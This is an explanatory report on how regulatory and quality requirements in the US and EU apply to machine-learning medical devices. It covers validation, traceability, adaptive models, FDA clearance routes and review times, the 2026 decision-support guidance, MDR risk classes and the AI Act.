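# Regulatory and quality-standard obstacles to deploying machine learning in medicine and other regulated industries

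## What regulated industries require, and why learned models fit the rules badly

In medicine, drug manufacturing, aviation and banking, a company must show that a new product or process is fit for its purpose before putting it into service, and must often keep showing this for as long as it is in use. Regulators designed these requirements for machines, chemical processes and computer programs that engineers design in full. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and many of these requirements are hard for it to meet.

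Such programs can meet the rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use artificial intelligence, the first in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Most are in radiology, cardiology and neurology. But the maker of each device had to produce kinds of evidence that training a program does not by itself provide.

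These industries normally require proof before use because the person at risk cannot judge the product. A patient cannot inspect a pacemaker, and the harm from a bad one may be irreversible. Software adds another difficulty, because a design fault reaches every customer. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), still the agency's basic text on the subject, notes that anyone can make thousands of identical copies of a program and that the hard part is getting the original right.

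### Validation, quality standards and approval

"Regulation" here covers three kinds of requirement: validation, quality standards and approval. To validate a product, its maker gathers evidence that it does its intended job for its users. Quality standards apply to how the company works. A maker of medical devices must run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling design, production, changes and complaints, and inspectors audit it. Since February 2026 the US version of this rule has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Approval is permission to sell. In the United States the FDA grants it by one of several routes. In the European Union, private organisations that the member states designate do much of the assessing under the Medical Device Regulation and now also the AI Act.

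The three overlap, and a company can use the same records for its quality system and its FDA application, but they do not always apply together. If a device company installs a learned model to sort customer complaints, nobody outside the company has to approve the model, since it is not a medical device. The company must still validate it, because the FDA requires validation of any software that automates part of a device maker's quality system. How much validation is enough depends on the intended use, which is the maker's statement of what a product is for, who uses it and on whom.

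Engineers in these industries also distinguish verification from validation. In the FDA's terms, verification gives objective evidence that the output of each stage of development meets the requirements for that stage, while validation confirms that the specifications themselves "conform to user needs and intended uses". For a pair of spectacles, verification means checking that the finished lenses match the prescription, and validation means checking that the customer can read with them. If the optometrist wrote down the wrong prescription, perfectly ground lenses pass verification but fail validation.

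Regulatory vocabulary can mislead people who come from machine learning. They use a "validation set" to tune a model during development, which is close to the opposite of what an inspector means by validation.

### The X-ray program

The X-ray program is an invented example, modelled on products already on sale. It checks an adult's frontal chest X-ray and flags a suspected collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A hospital radiologist reads the flagged images first. The program does not mark a spot on the image or rule anything out. The radiologist still reads every unflagged image in the usual order, so a miss delays the diagnosis but does not in itself prevent it. The delay can be dangerous in a tension pneumothorax, where the trapped air builds up pressure. *Tension pneumothorax, is it a really life-threatening condition?*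 warns that even a patient who seems stable is at risk of sudden deterioration and possible cardiac arrest. A false flag also delays care, because it pushes other patients' images down the list.

The FDA created a legal category for such software in 2018, when it authorised a program called ContaCT, and set out the terms in its *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). Milvue's SmartChest, which the FDA cleared in May 2024 for collapsed lungs and for fluid around the lung, is a close real counterpart. Milvue trained it on 9,560 images from four French institutions, and 713 of those images showed a collapsed lung.

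Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, measured how much time a flag might save by running a flagging system on 97,651 radiographs from a 12-hospital group in the United States. Its flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. The system caught 24 of the 33 collapsed lungs that were unexpected and urgent enough to meet its criteria. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had used words such as "small" or "uncertain". The researchers hid the alerts from clinicians, so the trial run measured a possible gain in speed, not a benefit to patients.

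### Four assumptions behind the rules

Most rules on validation and approval assume that a written specification exists, that every function traces to a requirement, that the product stays the same after approval, and that tests on a sample of cases reliably indicate how it will perform on others. Hand-written software fits these assumptions fairly well.

The FDA holds that a company cannot complete software validation without an established requirements specification. For an infusion pump, an engineer can write one: if the sensor detects an air bubble above a certain size, stop the motor. Nobody can write the equivalent for the X-ray program, because nobody can state in terms of pixels what a collapsed lung looks like, which is why the maker has to train a model. The maker can specify a result instead. For qXR-PTX-PE, a similar product that the FDA cleared in 2023, the maker's criterion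 was an area under the curve above 0.95, which is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Sonawane and Baviskar, in *Risk-Based Validation of Software, Automation and Artificial intelligence in Pharmaceuticals*, describe the same shift in drug making, from requirements that list functions to requirements that set goals.

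So a specification does exist, but it is weaker, because it sets how well the program must perform overall and not what it must do with any particular image. In its test, qXR-PTX-PE missed 11 of 201 collapsed lungs and still met its criterion, whereas a single failure to stop would be a defect in the infusion pump.

Learned models meet traceability requirements even less well. Traceability means that a reviewer can start from any requirement and find the part of the design that fulfils it and the test that checks it, or start from a piece of code and find out why it is there. The FDA's order on triage software calls for a requirements document, a design document and a "traceability analysis", though nearly all such software now consists of learned models. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights jointly. The image-reading part of the model that Huang and colleagues used has 86 million,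 and nobody can identify the ones that stop the model from mistaking a fold of skin for the edge of a lung. A requirement can therefore be traced only to the model as a whole, and the maker has to continue the trace through the training data and test results.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, faces the same problem. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that conventional techniques "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design", and that such explanations do not readily extend to AI.

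Large conventional programs are also too complex to understand completely, and the FDA acknowledged in 2002 that even short programs can be very hard to understand fully. But a reviewer with enough time can, in principle, trace any line of conventional code to its purpose. A neural network's documentation contains no such explanation. Techniques that highlight which parts of an image influenced a result provide only part of one, because they show where the program's answer came from but not whether the reason was a good one.

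The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and traced 242 of them to software. In 192 of those (79%), the maker introduced the defect in a change after the first release. The figures are old, but they explain why the agency is wary of changes. After any change, even a small one, the maker must revalidate the software and run tests to show that the unchanged parts still work. This is practicable when a programmer edits one function. Retraining, however, typically shifts weights throughout a model, so there may be no unchanged parts, and the sensible course is to test everything again.

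A model can also get worse without being changed. For example, a hospital may buy a different X-ray machine or start to receive sicker patients, so that its images no longer resemble the training data. This is one form of drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or performance after it goes into use. The Congressional Research Service describes the US system as one that evaluates a device "at a point in time", on the expectation that it will remain largely unchanged. A fixed model meets that expectation, but its accuracy can still fall. FDA officials have argued, in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), that recurrent monitoring in the places where a model is used should therefore be central.

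That leaves testing a sample of inputs. No one can test a serious program on every input, and the FDA has long held that testing alone is usually not enough to establish confidence in software. The rest has to come from careful design and inspection of the code, which also help a tester choose what to test. If a dose calculator switches formula at a body weight of 40 kilograms, tests at 39, 40 and 41 cover the point where it is most likely to go wrong, and the tester can see from the code that nothing special happens at 60. A learned model has no such written branches. Testing every input is also impossible. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about 2.5 million digits.

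The evidence is therefore statistical, and it extends only to cases that resemble the sample. The maker of qXR-PTX-PE took 74% of its training data from India and 3.9% from the United States, then tested the program for collapsed lungs on 613 scans from American hospitals that had contributed no training data. The test provides good evidence about American adults but none about children. Regulators have responded by asking makers to describe a model's inputs where they cannot describe its logic. PIC/S, a body that links the medicines inspectorates of many countries, drafted rules for AI in drug factories in 2025. The draft, *Annex 22*, would require a company to describe the full range of data its model will receive, including rare variations, and to test the model on data that represent all of it.

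Of the four assumptions, a learned model fails traceability completely and meets the demand for a specification only in a weaker form. Sampling still works, but it has to supply evidence that design documents and code inspection used to help provide. Whether the product stays the same depends on what the maker does with the model after release.

### Locked and adaptive models

Most medical AI products do not keep learning as customers use them. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from 2019, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour by a defined learning process. It first learns, for instance from new cases, and then an update puts the new version into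 service, so it might flag an X-ray in March but not flag the same X-ray in April. The FAA calls locked algorithms "learned AI" and adaptive ones "learning AI", and distinguishes them by whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control.

Regulators treat locked and adaptive models differently because the maker of a locked model can give it a version number, test it and store it. An inspector can then repeat the test years later. But test results for an adaptive model may describe a version that is no longer running anywhere. The FDA wrote in 2019 that its traditional approach "was not designed for" adaptive technologies, and that the products it had authorised until then were typically locked. In December 2024 Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, still described the AI devices on the US market as locked. Makers can now ask the FDA to authorise a list of future changes along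 with the device, in what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan.

In drug manufacturing, the draft Annex 22 goes further and would bar adaptive models from critical uses. It would also bar models that may give different answers to identical inputs. These are separate properties, although the FDA's definition of "locked" combines them. A text generator with frozen weights never learns anything new, but it can word its answer differently each time. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had not settled on a final text by mid-2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the notice for a workshop that began on 30 June, lists the "validation paradigm for adaptive models" among its questions for outside experts.

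People also disagree about whether the law needs to change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the new legal powers it would need to oversee AI devices. Others argue that the FDA's existing powers are flexible enough.

Under the current rules, a company that wants to sell the X-ray program goes through roughly the same steps in order. First, the program's intended use determines the legal route. Record-keeping for the quality system has to start with the design, because nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards why an engineer chose one set of training images over another. The company then has to prove that the program performs well enough, and a regulator or another authorised body reviews the proof. Once hospitals are using the program, the company has to decide how to update it, and a large enough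 change can require another review.

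## Getting a medical system to market in the United States

The FDA has authority over software only when the software is a medical device, so a company must first determine whether its product qualifies. That depends on the intended use of each function. One product can contain both device and non-device functions, and the FDA's device rules apply only to the device functions.

### Which software counts as a device

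In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device. They include programs for running a hospital's administration, keeping patient records, storing or displaying data, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. Congress also took out some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care. Decision support is exempt only if its maker intends it to meet all four of the following conditions, which Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explained in a presentation called *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*:

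1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
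4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The X-ray program is a device because it fails the condition on images. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance that interprets the four conditions, counts X-rays as medical images and treats the identification of normal or abnormal structures as analysis. The program is a device even though a radiologist reads every image and the program only changes the order of reading, because this condition depends on what goes into the software, not on how much harm a mistake could do.

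A small change in the input can therefore change the legal result. Suppose the same company sold a tool that drafted a report summary from a radiologist's written findings, including a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such a tool if a clinician reviews and finalises the draft. If the tool worked out the findings from the image itself, the FDA would regulate it. The agency also treats a summary of what a legally marketed detection program found, such as the number of marks it placed on a scan, as medical information, so a second program could probably use the X-ray program's flag as an input without triggering the rule on images.

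The FDA makes a similar distinction for measurements. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Routine vital signs from separate examinations generally do not amount to a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous sampling.

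### What the FDA changed in January 2026

In its first final guidance on the four conditions, published in September 2022, the FDA interpreted "recommendation" narrowly. It treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk score for a particular disease. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, this brought tools that predict stroke or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under the agency's oversight.

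Software companies objected to the guidance, and an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the FDA to withdraw it, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs staff. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, argued that the policy could keep advanced tools out of electronic patient records, where they might be most useful. He also thought it conflicted with the purpose of the law, which he believed was to regulate digital tools by their clinical use rather than solely by their analytical sophistication or data sources.

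The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or instruction still fails the condition on recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other three conditions, the agency no longer intends to enforce its device requirements, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. That program needed authorisation under the 2022 guidance, but its maker can now sell it without any.

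The program is still legally a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), lawyers who compared the two versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that developers get the same result as they would from an exemption, but the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees a need. They also found it unusual that the agency made a revision of this size without asking for public comment. The FDA could reverse the policy without public comment too, which is a risk for any company that builds a business on it.

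The limits of the policy are also unclear. The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", according to *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, or say how far ahead a program must predict for the policy to apply. The heart program would need authorisation if it forecast trouble within the next 24 hours, because the prediction would bear on an urgent decision. Faruq and Deoras concluded that the policy covers a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The boundary presumably lies between one day and 90, so a company whose product predicts a week ahead has to guess or ask.

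A less prominent change may matter as much for learned models. To satisfy the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language the general approach (machine learning, for example), the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. Gonzalez and Newberger read the 2026 text as asking for less detail than the 2022 version, whose disclosure requirements they considered almost impossible to meet. Asking for less detail suits a model that nobody can trace line by line. A doctor with this information can judge whether the model is credible for patients like hers, but she cannot retrace how it reached one patient's score. It is debatable whether judging the model's credibility amounts to reviewing "the basis" of a recommendation, as Congress required.

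Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington saw no fundamental deregulatory shift, since most of the earlier policies remain (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger saw a push towards deregulation and asked whether the agency had put innovation ahead of patient safety, because a poorly validated risk score can mislead a doctor. Both views have some support. Nothing changed for software that reads images, which covers most authorised AI devices, but many makers of risk scores no longer need to apply. Makary had also promised a new regulatory framework for AI. He has since resigned, according to RealClearHealth's opinion article *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026).

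### A tool that predicts sepsis

A program that predicts sepsis from patient records is harder to classify than the X-ray program, because its inputs are usually acceptable. Laboratory results and separately recorded vital signs are medical information, and the program need not process images or continuous signals. Even so, Faruq and Deoras's list of devices includes software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a clinician. Such software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a decision that a clinician must make quickly.

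The FDA's concern about speed comes from automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the system gave no warning. The FDA reasons that this bias gets worse in an emergency, when the doctor has no time to weigh other information and so cannot really review the basis for the alert. The January policy does not help the maker, because it applies only to programs that fail the condition on recommendations alone, and the sepsis program also fails the condition on independent review.

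The FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours, as a new type of device. Under the agency's decision document, *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, clinicians may use this type of software only to supplement other evidence when deciding whether a patient has sepsis.

Medical Xpress' *AI tools shaping patient care are operating outside regulatory oversight* (2026) describes sepsis flags, cancer risk scores and alerts for deteriorating patients that run inside the record systems of nearly two-thirds of US hospitals. The FDA has never reviewed many of these tools. Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026), a think tank's submission to the US health department, reports that some makers deliberately design tools to fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, for instance by avoiding explicit medical claims.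 Others have dropped promising tools, citing the cost and complexity of authorisation, but the submission does not give the number of companies that have done so.

### 510(k), De Novo and PMA

If the software is a device, what its maker must submit to the FDA before sale depends mainly on the device's class and on whether a similar device is already on the market. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. All makers must register with the agency, report adverse events and run a quality management system, unless a specific exemption applies.

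Most AI devices are in the middle class and take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the federal device law. The applicant has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device legally on the market. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance test results. The maker of the X-ray program could choose SmartChest as its predicate, since SmartChest flags the same condition on the same kind of image. It would have to show that differences between the two learned models raise no new safety problem and that its program performs at least comparably. Applicants on this route often don't need a clinical trial.

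In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used the public summaries of 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 to examine the choice of predicates, the earlier devices with which new ones are compared. The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, and the oldest dated from 2006. Of the 141 different devices that served as main predicates, 50 did not use machine learning, so a learned model can gain clearance by comparison with conventional software. This is lawful and may be reasonable if both products do the same job and the tests are good. But the comparison shows only that the new device is about as safe and effective as the old one, which is weak reassurance if there was little evidence for the old one.

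De Novo is the route for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The applicant has to show that the device's benefits justify its risks and that a set of rules can control those risks. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new legal category and applies those rules, known as special controls, to every later device in it. The documents that the FDA requires from makers of triage software are special controls, including the traceability analysis that is poorly suited to learned models. Before 2012, a company could ask for De Novo classification only after the FDA had turned down its 510(k) application. It can now ask directly, and Sepsis ImmunoScore entered the market this way.

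Premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices. The applicant must provide direct evidence that its own device is safe and effective, and cannot rely on an earlier product instead. Later changes generally need an application called a supplement, unless the FDA has approved a change control plan in advance.

The FDA can also exempt whole types of middle-risk device from the 510(k) requirement, so that their makers don't have to submit an application. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that an exemption for several types of AI radiology device had been under consideration. The makers would still have to run a quality system and report adverse events, but the FDA would not check their performance claims before sale.

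### How many devices and how long review takes

In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) analysed the FDA's full list of AI devices, which contained 1,614 authorisations from September 1995 to June 2026. Of these, 96.2% were 510(k) clearances. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. There were another 181 in the first half of 2026, and that number is likely to grow because the FDA adds some devices late.

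The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has an entry for each authorisation, so a product can appear again when a new version of its software is cleared. After removing these repeats, Alshahrani counted 1,195 devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in. The list is also incomplete, since the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. It contained no generative AI device as of June 2026, and in August the agency asked for comments on how to regulate such devices, as Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*.

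*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared review times by route for all 952 entries on the list as of November 2024. Almarie and colleagues did the same for the 168 devices from 2024, measuring from submission to authorisation.

| Route | Authorisations to June 2026, from Alshahrani | Median review 1995–2024, from Zapotoczny and colleagues | Median review 2024, from Almarie and colleagues |
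|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 134 days (925 devices) | 151 days (159 devices) |
| De Novo | 40 | 264 days (23 devices) | 372 days (9 devices) |
| PMA | 21 | 349 days (4 devices) | no devices |

The 510(k) figures are the most reliable because they are based on hundreds of cases, but review times varied widely. Half of the reviews in the longer study took between 87 and 210 days, the shortest took 7 and the longest 722. The PMA median is based on only four devices, so it is very weak evidence of how long a PMA review usually takes. The higher medians for 2024 do not necessarily show that the FDA is slowing down, because the two studies cover different sets of devices and the 2024 study includes only about 70% of the devices now on the FDA's list for that year.

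Both studies also leave out part of the burden. They include only devices that the FDA authorised, so they omit any application that a company abandoned after a year of questions. They measure time from submission, after the company has collected its test images, paid radiologists to label them and written its documentation. However, the measured time includes any time the company took to answer the FDA's questions, so the agency is not responsible for all of it.

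The maker of the X-ray program could plan for a review of about five months, since radiology devices took a median of 146 days in 2024. A wider intended use might take longer. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a median of 162 days for devices with labelling specifically for patients under 18, against 134 for other devices, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Only 42 of the 952 entries had such labelling. Most makers evidently start with adults, as the invented company has done, and only seven of the 372 companies in the study later applied to extend a device to children.

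### The cost of going first

A De Novo applicant's work can help its competitors, because once the FDA has created the new category, the next company can cite the first device as a predicate and apply through 510(k), with the special controls already written. Alshahrani measured how often this happens by counting later clearances under the same product code, the FDA's label for each type of device. Of the 40 De Novo grants on the list, 22 had led to 181 later clearances by June 2026. Most of the grants without later clearances are recent, and 16 of the 19 grants made before 2023 had at least one.

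The 2018 grant for stroke-alert software accounts for 85 of the 181, from 27 groups of manufacturers. A 2017 grant for software that helps make diagnoses from breast MRI scans led to 21, and a 2021 grant for detecting polyps during colonoscopy led to 19.

The difference in review times is a rough measure of the burden on the first applicant. In 2024 the median De Novo review took 221 days longer than the median 510(k) review, and over the whole period from 1995 the gap was 130 days. Going first probably does not account for the whole gap, because devices without a predicate may also be harder to assess for other reasons. The figures also leave out the work of determining, without a precedent, what evidence the FDA will accept, which may well be a larger burden than the longer review.

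The first company also benefits, because it sells without a direct competitor until the next clearance and can use its own grant as the basis for its later products. Some of the 181 clearances went to the original applicants. Followers still have to test their own devices and meet the special controls.

The burden is lighter in radiology than in other fields. Only 1.5% of radiology authorisations were De Novo or PMA, compared with 11.2% elsewhere, and the gap remained after Alshahrani adjusted for the period. He suggests that this is because radiology built up a stock of predicates early, starting with a mammography program in 1998. If so, a company with a new chest X-ray tool can draw on more than twenty years of other companies' applications. A company with a new kind of prediction from patient records often has to choose between creating its own category and redesigning the product so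 that the FDA does not regulate it.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

Some hospitals also build their own models, mostly large academic ones with data scientists and years of patient records. The four conditions for exempt decision support concern what the software does, not who made it. In practice, however, internally developed models frequently fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). A hospital that built a sepsis alert and used it only on its own wards might never deal with the FDA, while a company selling the same alert would need authorisation.

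In 2026 Gottlieb argued in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress should write a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

The case for treating these models differently is fairly strong. The FDA's process assumes a company that sells one product to many hospitals and can spread the cost of an application over its sales. An academic hospital has one or a few sites and often nothing to sell. But it has the records of the patients on whom it will use the model, which a manufacturer usually lacks. It can test the model on those records before use and keep testing afterwards, and if performance falls, it can retrain the model or switch it off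 without waiting for a supplier.

One objection is that Congress does not need to act, because the FDA could in principle exempt hospital models or use enforcement discretion as it has for risk scores. Gottlieb could answer that the FDA can easily withdraw discretion, which makes it a poor basis for a hospital's long-term investment.

A more serious difficulty is that the patient's risk does not depend on who wrote the software. If a missed case of sepsis is dangerous enough to justify FDA review of a company's alert, it is just as dangerous when the hospital's own data science team built the alert. Lighter rules for hospitals would have to replace FDA review with some other check, and the hospital has an interest in the success of its own project. The value of that check would depend largely on whether someone outside the team that built the model had to examine the test results, and whether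 anyone outside the hospital could see them. Companies could also complain that they face competitors with lower regulatory costs.

Gottlieb's category covers models that a centre both develops and uses. Congress would also have to decide whether a centre that passes a model on to affiliated hospitals is still using its own tool or has become a supplier. Academic centres often belong to larger hospital groups, and a model that works at the main campus may do worse at a small affiliated hospital with older equipment and no data scientists.

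The Regulatory Review favours a rule that applies regardless of who built the model. It defends a federal disclosure requirement for decision support that made developers publish a schedule for validating and updating their tools, and argues that removing it leaves a gap in oversight after release. Disclosure costs a hospital much less than an FDA application but provides less protection, because doctors can see from a schedule when someone plans to check the model but can't be sure that anyone will act on the result.

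## Getting a medical system to market in the European Union

In the European Union, which has no counterpart to the FDA for medical devices, private organisations called notified bodies do most of the assessing. They work under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, and manufacturers pay their fees. A manufacturer whose product passes can put the CE mark on it and sell it in every EU country. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and can order unsafe products off the market.

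The MDR also has no counterpart to the FDA's 510(k) pathway. Under strict conditions, a company may rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, but it must still show that its own product meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements.

### Risk classes and Rule 11

The MDR treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Programs that only store or transmit records are not covered. The EU has no equivalent of Congress's exemption for decision support that a doctor can review, so the heart-risk program that the FDA now leaves alone would be a regulated device in Europe.

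Devices fall into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. For most class I products the maker declares conformity itself. From class IIa upwards it needs a certificate from a notified body. Rule 11, in an annex to the MDR, decides the class of most software:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa.
- It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
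- Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

Rule 11 leaves very little medical software in class I, because most of it provides information used to make decisions. Many makers of stand-alone programs certified their own products under the older EU directives, but now need a certificate from a notified body. Those with a product on sale before May 2021 have until the end of 2028 to get one, provided they applied by 26 May 2024 and do not significantly change the product in the meantime.

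The wording is hard to apply. A wrong diagnosis of almost anything could indirectly cause a death, so a strict reader could put nearly all diagnostic software in class III. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities chaired by the European Commission, has published guidance that narrows the rule. Under the guidance, the class depends on how serious the patient's situation is and how far the clinical decision depends on the software. Its example of a class III product is software that analyses images to make treatment decisions about patients with acute stroke.

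The X-ray program does less than that, since it only changes the reading order. But a collapsed lung can become an emergency, and the guidance generally puts software that steers care in a critical situation in class IIb. The company might argue for class IIa because the radiologist still reads every image. The company would need a notified body in either case.

### The assessment step by step

Suppose the company settles on class IIb. The usual procedure then runs as follows.

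1. The company writes down the intended use, sets up a quality management system and compiles the technical documentation. This file covers the design, the risks, the verification and validation, and a clinical evaluation, which is a reasoned review of the evidence that the product works and is safe in patients.
2. It applies to a notified body whose designation covers software of this kind. It may not have an application for the same product with two notified bodies at once.
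3. The notified body decides whether to take the application and signs a contract.
4. Its auditors visit the company and check the quality management system.
5. Its reviewers assess the technical documentation. For most class IIa and IIb devices they may take a sample from the maker's range, but a company with one product will have that product in the sample.
6. If the auditors and reviewers are satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate for up to five years. The company signs a declaration of conformity, registers the product and puts on the CE mark.

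The notified body then returns for an audit at least once a year and must also make unannounced visits. It can also return earlier if the product changes significantly. Unlike a 510(k) clearance in the United States, the certificate expires.

A notified body may explain its process and discuss an application, but may not act as the company's consultant. Companies also have less precedent to copy than in the American system, where each new type of device results in a public set of special controls. Two notified bodies can judge the same evidence differently. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), a summary of the Commission's reform plan, reports that an official evaluation found, among other faults, that notified bodies and authorities apply the law inconsistently.

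### How long certification takes and what it costs

A 2022 survey of manufacturers by their European trade association put the average time to an MDR certificate at 13 to 18 months. The Commission's surveys of notified bodies have also found that a year or more is usual. The median 510(k) review takes four to five months. The MDR and 510(k) figures both include the time a company spends answering questions, but not the work it does before applying. The industry survey dates from the worst period of the backlog, when the industry was campaigning for relief, so 18 months is better treated as a cautious planning figure than as a current average.

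The backlog arose because the MDR required nearly every certified device to be assessed again. By October 2022, according to the Commission, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, while more than 20,000 certificates under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024. Only 36 notified bodies held an MDR designation at the time. Their number has since risen to about 50, and the EU has moved the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk.

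The extensions did not remove the underlying problems, which the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, describes as structural. Its progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), also records that supply shortages and withdrawals of critical devices followed the new rules. The evaluation covered the period up to the end of 2024 and found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout's summary for the European Parliament, *Medical devices* (2026).

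Total cost is harder to establish. Notified bodies have to publish their standard fees, but the bill depends on how many hours the reviewers spend, and a company also pays for its own staff and evidence. The Commission estimates that its proposed reform would save 3.3 billion euros a year, including 2.4 billion in administrative costs. The estimate covers all medical devices and laboratory tests, so it can't be used to price an AI product. It also comes from the institution promoting the reform, which did not carry out a full impact assessment because, it said, the key features of the law would stay the same.

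Some relief has come without a change to the MDR itself. An implementing regulation of 4 May 2026 is meant to make notified bodies' assessments more predictable and consistent, and MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, welcomed it in its newsletter, *MedTech Monthly* (2026). The association also wants the EU to join the Medical Devices Single Audit Programme fully. Under that programme, one audit of a company's quality management system satisfies several jurisdictions (MedTech Europe, *MDR/IVDR revision*, 2026). For a company selling the X-ray program on both sides of the Atlantic, full membership would remove a repeated audit but not the separate reviews of the product.

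### Devices that hospitals make for their own use

Europe already has a rule for the problem that Gottlieb wants Congress to solve in the United States. A hospital or other health institution may make a device and use it on its own patients without a notified body or a CE mark. The device must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, and the institution must have a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use. It may not make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity. It must also justify its claim that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance.

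This last condition narrows the exemption. A university hospital could build a model for a rare disease, but it would struggle to justify making its own version of the X-ray program, because companies already sell such software. The ban on transfers means that affiliated hospitals may share a model only if they belong to the same legal entity.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, applies to AI in every industry and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A device is high-risk if the AI is the product itself, or a safety component of it, and the product needs a third-party assessment under the law for its sector. Software that needs a notified body's assessment because of Rule 11 is therefore also high-risk under the AI Act. Class I software avoids both the assessment and the high-risk category, and a model that a hospital makes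 under the exemption appears to as well.

The X-ray program will be high-risk because the AI is the product, but AI inside a larger machine may not be. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes functions that serve only user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience from the definition of "safety function". A feature that helps a technician work faster at a scanner might now fall outside that definition, although a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. The change could affect the many manufacturers that build AI into imaging machines.

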